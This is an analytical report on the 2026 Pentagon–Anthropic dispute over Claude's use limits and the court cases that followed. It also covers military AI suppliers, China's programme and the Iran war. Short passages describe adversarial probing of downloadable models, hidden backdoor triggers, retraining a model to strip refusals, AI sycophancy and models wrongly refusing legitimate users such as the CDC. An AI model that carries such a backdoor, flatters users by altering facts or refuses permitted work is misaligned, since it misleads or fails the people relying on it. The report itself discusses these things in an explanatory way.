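In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), Anthropic's Claude was the first leading language model the Pentagon had approved for classified networks. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning fully autonomous weapons.

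That autumn, during talks about adding Claude to the Pentagon's platform for staff, GenAI.mil, officials asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language.

Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro,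 on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested it was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude, or he would designate the company a supply chain risk. He also raised the opposite threat of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

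On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with the company. The war in Iran began the next day, while Claude was still running inside Maven.

On 4 March, Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, which the government had never before applied to an American company. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

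### The case for "any lawful use"

An elected government answers to voters, legislators and courts for how it uses force. A software company such as Anthropic doesn't, and voters who think a war is wrong can't remove its chief executive. AFPI, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

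The practical argument against letting suppliers set their own limits is just as strong. Officers who plan around a tool need to know that it will work during the operation, when there may be no time to consult the supplier's lawyers. The two sides may also interpret a written limit differently. Suppose Claude sorts reports about missile launchers, and drones that choose their own targets later attack some of those launchers. The company and the Pentagon could disagree in good faith about whether this breaks a ban on autonomous warfare, because officials and engineers still don't agree on what makes a weapon autonomous. If eight suppliers each had their own wording, planners would have to check eight sets of limits.

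All of this is a good reason for the Pentagon not to buy a product whose limits it dislikes, but a weaker reason to stop a shipbuilder from using that product for payroll, as Hegseth's order to contractors would have done.

### The case for a developer's limits

A product can be unfit for a lawful use. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits on Claude's use came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including how they fail, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. An aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum speed for similar reasons.

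The law may also be out of date, or it may change. Amodei argued that lawmakers wrote the existing rules without AI surveillance in mind. Government agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, but until recently they needed people to piece them together. Spending two hours on each of 330 million Americans would occupy about 330,000 analysts for a year. Software could remove that practical limit without any change in the law. For weapons, the main US rule is an internal Pentagon directive, so a supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" also agrees to whatever the department later decides to allow.

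These arguments don't support both limits equally. The objection to autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability, so it should weaken as models improve, and the Pentagon can test reliability for itself. The objection to mass surveillance is mainly about rights, and a more capable model would make the problem worse. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how Claude fails, but it has no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should accept. It can still turn down a sale over that question, as any company can. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

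Both sides also overstated the power of the limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power", but the company could not see or block forbidden uses of a copy it had handed over. The limits therefore protected the public only as far as the Pentagon chose to honour them.

Training a model to refuse is a more effective restriction, but it can also block users by mistake. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but an officer in the middle of an operation might not be able to wait for a similar fix.

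### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. Both laws cover hidden dangers in technology the government buys, but they define the danger differently.

| | District court, San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
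| The danger | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found little support for the designation except a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". By the time she ruled, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had secret access to deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It was left arguing that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's hostile statements to the press. Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for speech. She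 also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court comparing financial harm to "a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" and Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

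In September Rao joined Judge Gregory Katsas in ruling for the Pentagon. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote off switch, but Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the military can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". According to Bot Mutiny, he accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law covers what a company does, whatever its reasons.

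Katsas also took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing an operation to fail. Any language model can refuse unexpectedly, so replacing Claude with a competitor's model would remove Anthropic's limits but not this risk.

Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the 2018 law to counter deliberate, deceptive sabotage and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and risking a designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, notes in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "deny" to mean declining to grant something. On that reading, almost any developer that trains its model to refuse a task could count as a supply chain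 risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to other threats.

The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, and some evidence supports each view. Hegseth had named the contract term as his condition three days before the ban, which supports the appeals court's view. But Lin was also judging Hegseth's order that contractors end all business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. The need to protect military networks does not easily explain that order.

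On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition says the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. But estimating the odds also requires counting the requests the court turned down, and full appeals courts turn down most requests.

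The designation under the 2018 law still keeps Claude out of Pentagon work. MeriTalk reported in April that contractors could still use Claude for their other customers. According to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), Anthropic had said from the start that a designation under section 3252 could apply only to Pentagon contracts.

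### From one supplier to eight

The Pentagon responded to its dependence on Anthropic by approving more suppliers. *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that on 1 May it announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks. The total of eight overstates the choice of suppliers, because the companies provide different parts of the technology. Oracle mainly provides data centres and databases, and NVIDIA is best known for chips. Among the companies with new agreements, CSIS counts only SpaceX, OpenAI and Google as frontier AI companies, and it found it unclear which of their models, if any, would be available in Maven.

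The Pentagon said it would use the companies' products for "lawful operational use", according to DW. The detailed terms are secret. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released "no meaningful information" about the limits in the contracts. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, reportedly with an agreed "safety layer". Amodei called that layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was describing a competitor, so his opinion needs some caution, but it is fair to ask what the layer restricts. It restricts very little unless it can stop a lawful use, in which case the Pentagon gave OpenAI something it had refused Anthropic. Publishing the clause would probably show which is true.

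The June presidential memorandum on national security AI called for reliable and controllable systems but also, as Kane and Chaudhry note, for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A developer's restriction could count as one of those barriers, as it does under Hegseth's contract rule, or as part of what makes the system reliable.

### What extra models do not replace

Michael said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not simply start using other models, because connecting software to classified systems is a lot of work. A spare model helps only if staff have already installed and tested it. Even then, it can't replace the platform that connects it to the data.

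In a hypothetical case, each model supplier has a 10% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year, and the platform has a 2% chance. With one model supplier, the chance of losing the whole tool is about 12%. With three that can replace each other immediately, it falls to 2.1%, and with eight to 2.0%. With three or more suppliers, almost all the remaining risk comes from the platform. The calculation assumes that suppliers fail independently, which is optimistic if several of them use the same data centres.

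Michael promised that "never again we'll be single-threaded with any one model". He did not extend that promise to platforms, and the Pentagon's dependence on Palantir is growing. The ceiling of Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, and the 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system that helps direct weapons fire. Palantir also provides tools that let staff build their own AI assistants inside Maven. Each assistant they build makes switching to another platform more work, because staff would have to rebuild it as well as reconnect the data.

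Palantir says its software works with many different models. That makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one model developer, but it still depends on Palantir when the models change. The company is unlikely to refuse to serve the Pentagon, because government work is a large part of its business. Higher prices and technical failures are more likely. The Pentagon could limit both by keeping its data in formats that other software can read, and by having some units regularly practise on a different system.

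### Models that nobody can switch off

A downloadable model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. An armed force can then run it on its own computers without the developer's help. DW describes Reflection, one of the eight approved suppliers, as a start-up that makes powerful open-source AI.

| | On the supplier's servers | Sealed copy on a classified network | Downloadable model |
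|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier switch it off? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the supplier see how people use it? | Usually | No | No |
| Who can retrain it? | The supplier | The supplier | Anyone with a copy |
| Can an enemy study it? | By asking it questions | Only with a stolen copy | Yes, in full |

Claude Gov belongs in the middle column, so a downloadable model is no better protection against a sudden shutdown than what the Pentagon already had. The downloadable model's advantage comes later, because a military can retrain it on its own, including to remove refusals, and doesn't need the developer's agreement for every new version.

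Licences for downloadable models are very hard to enforce. The American company Meta forbade military use in its licence for Llama, but Chinese military researchers adapted an early version of the model for intelligence work.

An enemy can also download the model and test millions of misleading reports on it before a war, looking for wording that makes it ignore a real threat. Retraining would change the model's weaknesses but might not remove them. Whoever trained the model may also have hidden a trigger in it, so that it behaves normally until a particular phrase appears. Testers can't try every phrase, and publishing the weights helps only a little because nobody can yet read them the way an engineer reads program code. A sealed model can contain a hidden trigger too, but the Pentagon has a contract with its maker and can demand to know how the maker trained it.

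It seems sensible for a force to use the best commercial model for most work and keep a downloadable one, already tested, in reserve for essential tasks. The reserve model would often be weaker, so staff would need to know which of those tasks it does well enough.

### What an ally controls

Allies that buy the whole system have less control over it than the Pentagon does. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, and CSIS lists allies among the system's users. An ally's commanders still decide whether to attack and under which rules. But the US government can threaten an American company with the Defense Production Act, a power that European and Asian governments lack. If Washington excludes a model from its own networks, allies that share the system may have to give up that model too, even if they disagree.

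Allies depend on American data too. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, and the satellite company Maxar suspended Ukraine's access to images supplied through a US government programme. Ukraine still had video from its own drones. In the same situation, an ally whose version of Maven relied mainly on American satellites would still have had working software, but much less data to show on the map.

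Building a separate system would give an ally more control, but it would be expensive and make it harder to fight alongside US forces. Negotiating the terms before buying is cheaper. An ally could insist on a copy of the model that runs on its own servers, the right to test each new version before installing it, and a second model ready for use. It could also keep its own target data and list of protected sites in a form that other software can read. To find out how much it controls, it could disconnect the system from American suppliers and data for a day during an exercise and record which tasks its staff could no longer do.

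## Whether a lead in AI becomes a lasting military advantage

Suppliers sell similar tools to several countries, and anyone can copy a downloadable model. A lead in AI therefore lasts only if rivals can't copy it, can't use it as effectively, or can't find a cheap way to counter it. The Pentagon's leaders want to stay ahead by moving faster. Political scientists who study military technology put more weight on organisation, data and human judgement. Some writers on advanced AI think one country could get so far ahead that nobody would catch up.

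### "Speed wins"

The Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and calls cycle time and adoption rates "decisive variables". Annett agrees that differences in the ability and speed of decision-making "will prove to be decisive". Raska's *Will AI-Driven "Super-OODA Loops" Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (RSIS, 2025) projects almost instant, largely autonomous decision loops within two decades.

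The argument is strongest if early users learn things that late users can't buy. A staff that has worked with AI agents for two years knows which of the agents' answers to distrust, and an opponent won't get that knowledge by installing the same software. But if most of the benefit comes from the model itself, the lead ends when the opponent gets a similar model. The strategy also lists American strengths that have little to do with speed, such as computing power, capital markets and operational data that "no other military can replicate". If the data really can't be replicated, the United States could move more slowly without losing its advantage.

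Evidence that late adopters regularly catch up within months would count against the claim that the speed of adopting AI decides who holds the military advantage. So would a trial in which units that got each new model within 30 days did no better than similar units that got it after six months. The Pentagon could run such a trial cheaply by choosing at random which units get each release first.

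### Absorbing a technology

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, expects the advantage to go to whoever can adopt a technology widely. In his theory of adoption capacity, a new way of fighting spreads slowly if it costs a lot or requires armed forces to reorganise, and quickly if it does neither. Britain built the first aircraft carriers, for example, but by 1941 the American and Japanese navies had reorganised around them more thoroughly.

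Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which had thousands of uses, rather than to a particular weapon. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expects this range of uses to limit the advantage of going first, because so many companies and countries are investing. He has also worried that American companies will make the breakthroughs while the US government adopts them slowly. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, he says China may "get there later, but adopt the upside faster".

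According to *Engines of power*, the Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but Russia's electrical industry was too weak to exploit military electrification as fully as Britain did. Russia's lead in one application gave it little advantage because it lacked the industry to spread the others.

A force that uses an older AI model widely can gain more than one that uses the newest model in only a few units. Suppose the newest model makes a unit that uses it well 50% more effective, and last year's model makes it 40% more effective. A force that uses the newest model well in 10% of its units gains 5% overall, while a rival that uses last year's model well in 60% of its units gains 24%. The first force would need to use the newest model well in 48% of its units to match its rival.

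The US military may struggle to adopt AI. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) argues that its gap in adapting to AI is institutional, not technological, and that shortages push adversaries to make more lethal use of what they have. Kane and Chaudhry fear that adoption will stay confined to a few offices. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler, drawing on experience as an Army aviation officer, finds that AI is spreading in intelligence analysis and decision support but expects more trouble with physical systems such as drones.

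However, some tools don't need many users. The 20-person targeting cell in the Scarlet Dragon exercises served a whole corps. The theory would be less plausible if forces that used AI only in a few such cells got most of the benefit, or if a well-organised country started late and never caught up.

### Cheap prediction, scarce judgement

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) treats AI as a cheaper way to make predictions, which here means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a launcher. When one input gets cheaper, the inputs used with it become more valuable. Cheap drone video, for example, made analysts scarce. If AI makes prediction cheap, the scarce inputs will be good data and the judgement to decide what to predict and which outcomes matter most.

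In a passage that OODA Loop quotes, they write that organisations will make more predictions but won't necessarily perform better. In the abstract, reproduced in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), they forecast that armed forces will become more complex and that rivals will attack each other's data and judgement. They expect uncertainty and controversy rather than "decisive shifts in military power". Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* adds that machines may replace people where a problem is well defined and data is plentiful, but that such problems are rare in war.

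Later evidence fits much of this. Planning software did well in the Air Force's DASH experiments, where the problems were fairly well defined, while language models did less well at working out what a vague crisis required. Accurate data was missing in Minab, where the database still listed a school as a military building. Ukraine's use of its drone footage in diplomacy also suggests that good data has become valuable.

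Current language models, however, can now do some of the judgement work that Goldfarb and Lindsay reserved for people, such as suggesting what a commander should find out next. Deciding how much risk to civilians an attack on a bridge justifies is harder to hand over. A model can propose an answer, but no data can show whether it is right, and a person still has to take responsibility for it.

The theory would look wrong if headquarters cut most of their staff and still made good decisions in unfamiliar situations, or if forces with poor data did about as well as forces with good data. Testers could check the second possibility by giving one copy of a model complete reports and another copy reports with gaps and old entries, then comparing their plans.

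### A lead nobody can catch

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, considers a much larger lead. They argue that an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work could speed up every kind of weapons research at once. If it could also improve AI itself, the leading country would keep pulling further ahead. That country might then find a way to prevent nuclear retaliation, perhaps by tracking a rival's submarines or building reliable missile defences. The three expect rivals to foresee this and to threaten or sabotage the leader's AI projects first.

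Critics expect nuclear deterrence to hold. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, much as Scharre does, that a disarming strike would have to work almost perfectly. They added that the attacker could not rehearse it. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that looking for the AI equivalent of a nuclear weapon misses the point, because AI is a general-purpose technology. This describes present systems well, but it doesn't address the argument about future AI that could invent such weapons.

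A stronger reply is that hardware takes time to build. Suppose a country leads by one year, and its AI designs a sensor that can find submarines. If manufacturing and placing thousands of sensors takes five years, the rival will spend the last four with AI as good as the one that designed the sensor, and can use it to look for a countermeasure. To prevent this, the lead would have to grow quickly, or the AI would have to speed up the factories too. Software needs no factory, so a cyberattack on the computers that control a rival's nuclear forces seems the most plausible way to turn a short lead into a decisive one.

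Nuclear weapons also protect a country against only some kinds of defeat. A government can keep its missiles safe and still lose allies, markets and influence to a rival that has grown much richer through AI.

The claim that a lead in AI becomes a lasting military advantage is hard to disprove, because its supporters can always say that AI isn't advanced enough yet. To make the claim testable, they would need to say in advance which capabilities would be enough. If one country's best AI stayed well ahead for several years and its navy got no better at finding the other side's submarines, that would be evidence against the claim. A navy that could track every rival missile submarine for months would be even stronger evidence for it.

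### China's programme

China is the main comparison for the United States because it has its own leading AI companies, a huge manufacturing industry and armed forces with similar ambitions. It plans to modernise those forces in overlapping phases: mechanisation (modern equipment), informatisation (networks that share information) and intelligentisation (AI that automates operations and supports decisions). Chinese strategists call the kind of war they are preparing for "intelligentized" warfare.

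InternetUA reports that Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the Chinese army's engineering university, wrote in the journal *China Military Science* that algorithms should create optimal plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time. Another article in the journal proposed a more limited role, in which AI would help commanders process information and draw up plans. In July Xi Jinping called for wider military use of AI and autonomous technology.

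Researchers have gone further in simulation. In 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a team at the Chinese military's Joint Operations College had built an AI commander, confined to the laboratory, that held the top command role in simulated wars.

Public evidence about what Chinese forces actually use is much thinner.

| Reported use of AI | Public evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
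| Planning and command aids | Journal articles by officers and researchers | What they recommend |
| AI commander | Research on a laboratory simulation | That it ran in a simulation |
| Command system running DeepSeek or Qwen | Procurement records seeking servers | That somebody in the military wanted it |
| Coding and AI agents on isolated networks | A US congressional report | That the military has explored it |

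The last two rows come from a report that two US House committees published in November. ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) says the report shows that the military is "actively using" domestic models in cyber training. But a procurement record doesn't show that the servers arrived, that staff use them or that they work. People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit also visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, an AI developer, several times, but the report does not say what they discussed.

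Public records may also understate the programme, since the most secret purchases probably don't appear in them. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* quotes the security researcher Carlos Perez, who points out that China runs models outsiders can't examine, so the real gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

Zhu's call for automated decisions is hard to reconcile with the Chinese military's official position that a commander, not a machine, must make the final decision. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles in the military's official newspaper, the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, and found 45 that insisted on this position in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Most of that increase reflects the growth in the newspaper's writing about AI, from 967 articles to 2,513.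 The share of AI articles insisting on the position rose only from about 4.7% to 6.1%. These articles are evidence of policy, but weak evidence of what officers would do in a war.

Lim notes that Xi has been removing experienced commanders. Five of the six members he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are gone, and the post of chief of the Joint Staff is vacant. Lim sees both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI as responses to Xi's distrust of the army's competence. This is plausible, but the newspaper's interest in AI began growing years before the latest removals, so the purges can't fully explain it.

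Chinese military publications are frank about the military's weaknesses. For about a decade they have complained of the "five incapables", commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that in June the army newspaper warned of AI sycophancy, in which a model alters facts to suit its user's biases. This is a risk for any army, but it may be worse in one where officers fear for their careers, because the staff who should correct a flattering model may be telling the commander the same thing.

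The evidence on hardware is mixed. InternetUA reports that at least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese military have tried to obtain advanced Nvidia chips, which suggests that domestic chips don't meet all their needs. The Modern War Institute argues that looser US export rules have already eroded much of the American lead in computing. It also says that China has more than twice the electricity generating capacity of the United States and is adding capacity 15 times as fast. Electricity matters most for training and running very large models, and much less for running a targeting model on a drone.

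If organisation determines whether a lead in AI becomes a lasting military advantage, Beijing should worry more about its purges of military officers than about its limited access to advanced chips. Outsiders could learn a lot about how well China's forces are organised from a large exercise in which units lost contact with headquarters and had to act on their own.

### What the strikes on Iran achieved

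The Iran war is the closest we have to a test of what faster targeting can achieve. The United States and Israel had far better AI and air power, and Iran could do little to stop the strikes. CBS News (2026) and the Washington Examiner's *Iran’s capabilities ‘significantly degraded’ but still a threat to Strait of Hormuz* reported the list of results that Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, gave the Senate in May.

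| Target | Cooper's claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missile, drone and naval industry | More than 85% damaged or destroyed | Israeli analysis also describes devastated industries |
| Air-defence missile systems | 82% destroyed | US forces struck air defences again in November |
| Naval mines | More than 90% destroyed | Up to 800 or so left, from a stock of over 8,000 |
| Missiles and mobile launchers | "Significantly degraded" | Intelligence estimates that 70% or more survived |

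The last row is the most important for AI. Air Force Times' *Iran military threat is diminished but not eliminated, CENTCOM chief says* cites a New York Times report that US intelligence agencies believed Iran still had about 70% of its missiles and access to a similar share of its mobile launchers. A confidential CIA assessment put the figure at more than three-quarters, according to press reports that a senator raised at the hearing. Cooper replied that the public numbers were "not accurate", Medill reports, but did not give his own.

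If the estimates are roughly right, the campaign did best against targets that can't move. Factories stay in place for decades, so planners could list them long before the war. A faster kill chain should help most against mobile launchers, which may be exposed only briefly. But many launchers may have been in tunnels, where no software could have detected them.

The political results are worse for the United States. The opening strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, but the Iranian government survived. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) credits a "mosaic defense" that Iran adopted in 2005, which lets local commanders keep fighting if strikes kill their leaders. Iran then shut the Strait of Hormuz, a route for much of the world's oil, and attacked neighbouring states. Officials told reporters that Washington had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait.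 That misjudgment was a failure of orientation in Boyd's sense, and finding targets faster did not correct it.

Iran had moved the war to a contest where targeting speed mattered less. Shipowners and insurers decide whether a strait is safe enough to use, and a few hundred mines and some drones can keep them away. In May Iran could still strike the United Arab Emirates and threaten shipping, according to *US Central Command chief* in Arab News.

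Analysts disagree about who came out ahead. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War at Six Months* (2026), Steven Cook describes a stalemate that will amount to a strategic defeat for Washington unless it can reverse its setbacks, especially in the strait. James Jeffrey, a former US ambassador, argues in The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn’t Win the War* (2026) that three years of regional conflict have left Iran much weaker. They differ partly because Jeffrey counts from October 2023, which includes Iran's earlier losses, while Cook mainly judges the war that began in February 2026. In *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (2026), Ben-Yishai estimates that Iran's nuclear programme lost three to five years, but notes that the country still has its uranium.

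A ceasefire in April and a memorandum of understanding in June stopped most of the fighting but did not settle the conflict. In early November, US forces carried out limited strikes on Iranian air defences while Tehran was considering new proposals from Qatar, according to Associated Press' *US carries out fresh strikes on Iran* (2026). President Trump then called further attacks "highly unlikely" if talks progressed (Salem, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026). By 18 November, Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026) described the talks as frozen and the US naval blockade as still in force.

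The outcome is evidence against "speed wins" if the slogan means that a faster decision loop is enough for victory. AI may still have helped, since a slower campaign might have achieved less with greater losses. Supporters can also fairly answer that the Pentagon wrote the slogan for a race with China that Iran was never part of.

### When the missiles run low

The supply of munitions limited the war, and software could not fix that. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), which uses CSIS estimates of how many munitions US forces fired in the 39 days before the ceasefire. The last column shows the remaining stock divided by average daily use.

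| Munition | Share of stock used | Time the rest would last at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| THAAD interceptors | 53–81% | 9–35 days |
| Patriot interceptors | 45–61% | 25–47 days |
| Precision Strike Missiles | About 45% | About 48 days |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | About one-third | About 78 days |

The pace of fighting slowed after the first days, so the stocks would probably have lasted somewhat longer than this. Officials have given conflicting accounts of how serious the shortage is. Trump said in September that the country had more munitions than it could think of using, while the Pentagon's inspector general reported "strategic inventory shortfalls", according to Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026). Munitions made up two-thirds of the $33.4 billion the war had cost by the end of June.

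CSIS's *Last Rounds?* concluded at the ceasefire that the United States could continue this war under any plausible scenario and that the danger lay in future wars. In July, however, an official told The Washington Post that there weren't enough munitions to "safely sustain operations" in a wider war, according to JINSA's *Arsenal of Procrastination* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *The Munitions Reckoning* (2026) cites a New York Times report from days later that Trump had shelved plans to escalate partly because interceptors were running low. A force can have enough missiles to keep attacking but too few interceptors to protect its bases and allies from retaliation. ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026) quotes analysts who thought a full-scale war was still possible.

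Rapid targeting does not seem to have caused most of the shortage. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran* (2026) cites a budget office estimate of $21.7 billion to replace what US forces had fired by 1 August. Interceptors account for $13.1 billion (60%) and cruise missiles for $7.3 billion. How many interceptors a force needs depends mainly on how much the enemy fires. AI could have saved many interceptors by finding launchers before they fired, but most launchers reportedly survived, which added to the number of interceptors used.

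The United States still has plenty of cheap guided bombs for attack. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* notes that these are as precise as a Tomahawk but require an aircraft to fly over enemy territory. That was often possible over Iran but would be far more dangerous over China, so US forces there would rely on long-range missiles, which are scarce. A faster kill chain would use up those missiles sooner. A force with 3,000 of them, using one per target, would run out in 30 days at 100 targets a day and in 10 days at 300. AI would then help more by identifying targets that aren't worth a missile than by speeding up strikes.

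Replacing the missiles will take much longer than updating the software. CSIS estimates that delivery takes two to four years from the signing of a contract, and the budget office expects some interceptors to take at least five years to replace even at a higher rate of production. *Munition Inventories* (Park, 2026) found in November that a few stocks were still critically short. Until factories replenish these stocks, the shortages would limit the advantage the Pentagon could gain from a lead in AI in a war over Taiwan.

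### Who else gains

Weaker states and armed groups may gain more from AI than the leading powers do. Scharre (2026) argues that cheap drones and AI are reducing the advantage of stronger militaries, and that the United States won't have the kind of lead in them that it once had in stealth aircraft and precision weapons. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for weapons that are accurate and cheap enough to use in large numbers. In the past, armed forces mostly had to choose between accuracy and numbers.

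The costs explain the appeal. US officials said in August that the military had fired about 2,050 interceptors of three main types. Dividing the budget office's $13.1 billion by that number gives roughly $6.4 million per interceptor, enough to buy about 180 drones at $35,000 each. This comparison overstates the problem because the most expensive interceptors are mainly for stopping ballistic missiles. CSIS also notes that the US Navy learned to shoot down Houthi drones with cheaper weapons.

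Cooper disputes that drones are still cheap. According to Janes, he told the Senate that the days of the $35,000 drone "are behind us" and that Iran's drones now have jet engines, advanced sensors and electronic warfare equipment. He was defending his command's use of expensive interceptors, but if he is right, the weaker side's costs are rising too. The levelling argument would fail if defenders could reliably destroy a drone for less than it cost to build.

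Downloadable models help small groups translate documents, write software and summarise reports, which they have rarely had the staff to do. The models don't provide satellites, labelled footage or trained crews. If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right about data, an armed group with a free model will remain far behind a state with the same model and its own sensors. The gap will be smallest when the group fights near home, where its members already know the ground.

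Whether defenders gain depends on who has to move. In Ukraine, Russian armour advanced fastest when fog blocked the view of the defenders' cameras, which suggests that good sensors usually help the side that can wait under cover. An invasion fleet crossing to Taiwan would be in full view for hours. But Taiwan's airfields can't move, and an attacker could prepare strikes on them years in advance, as the United States did with Iranian factories. Cheap sensors and weapons seem to favour whoever can hide, as defenders on land often can and Iran's launcher crews did in 2026. If forces with plenty of AI won a series of quick offensives against defenders who also had it, that would be good evidence that attackers gain more.

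Suppliers can gain even when no country does, because rivals that buy similar tools pay for them even if neither gets ahead. Munitions makers may be in a stronger position than AI companies, because buyers have fewer alternatives to them. CSIS counts five prime contractors in American aerospace and defence, down from 51 at the end of the Cold War. The IISS expects allies to face late deliveries and compete for limited American arms into the late 2020s.
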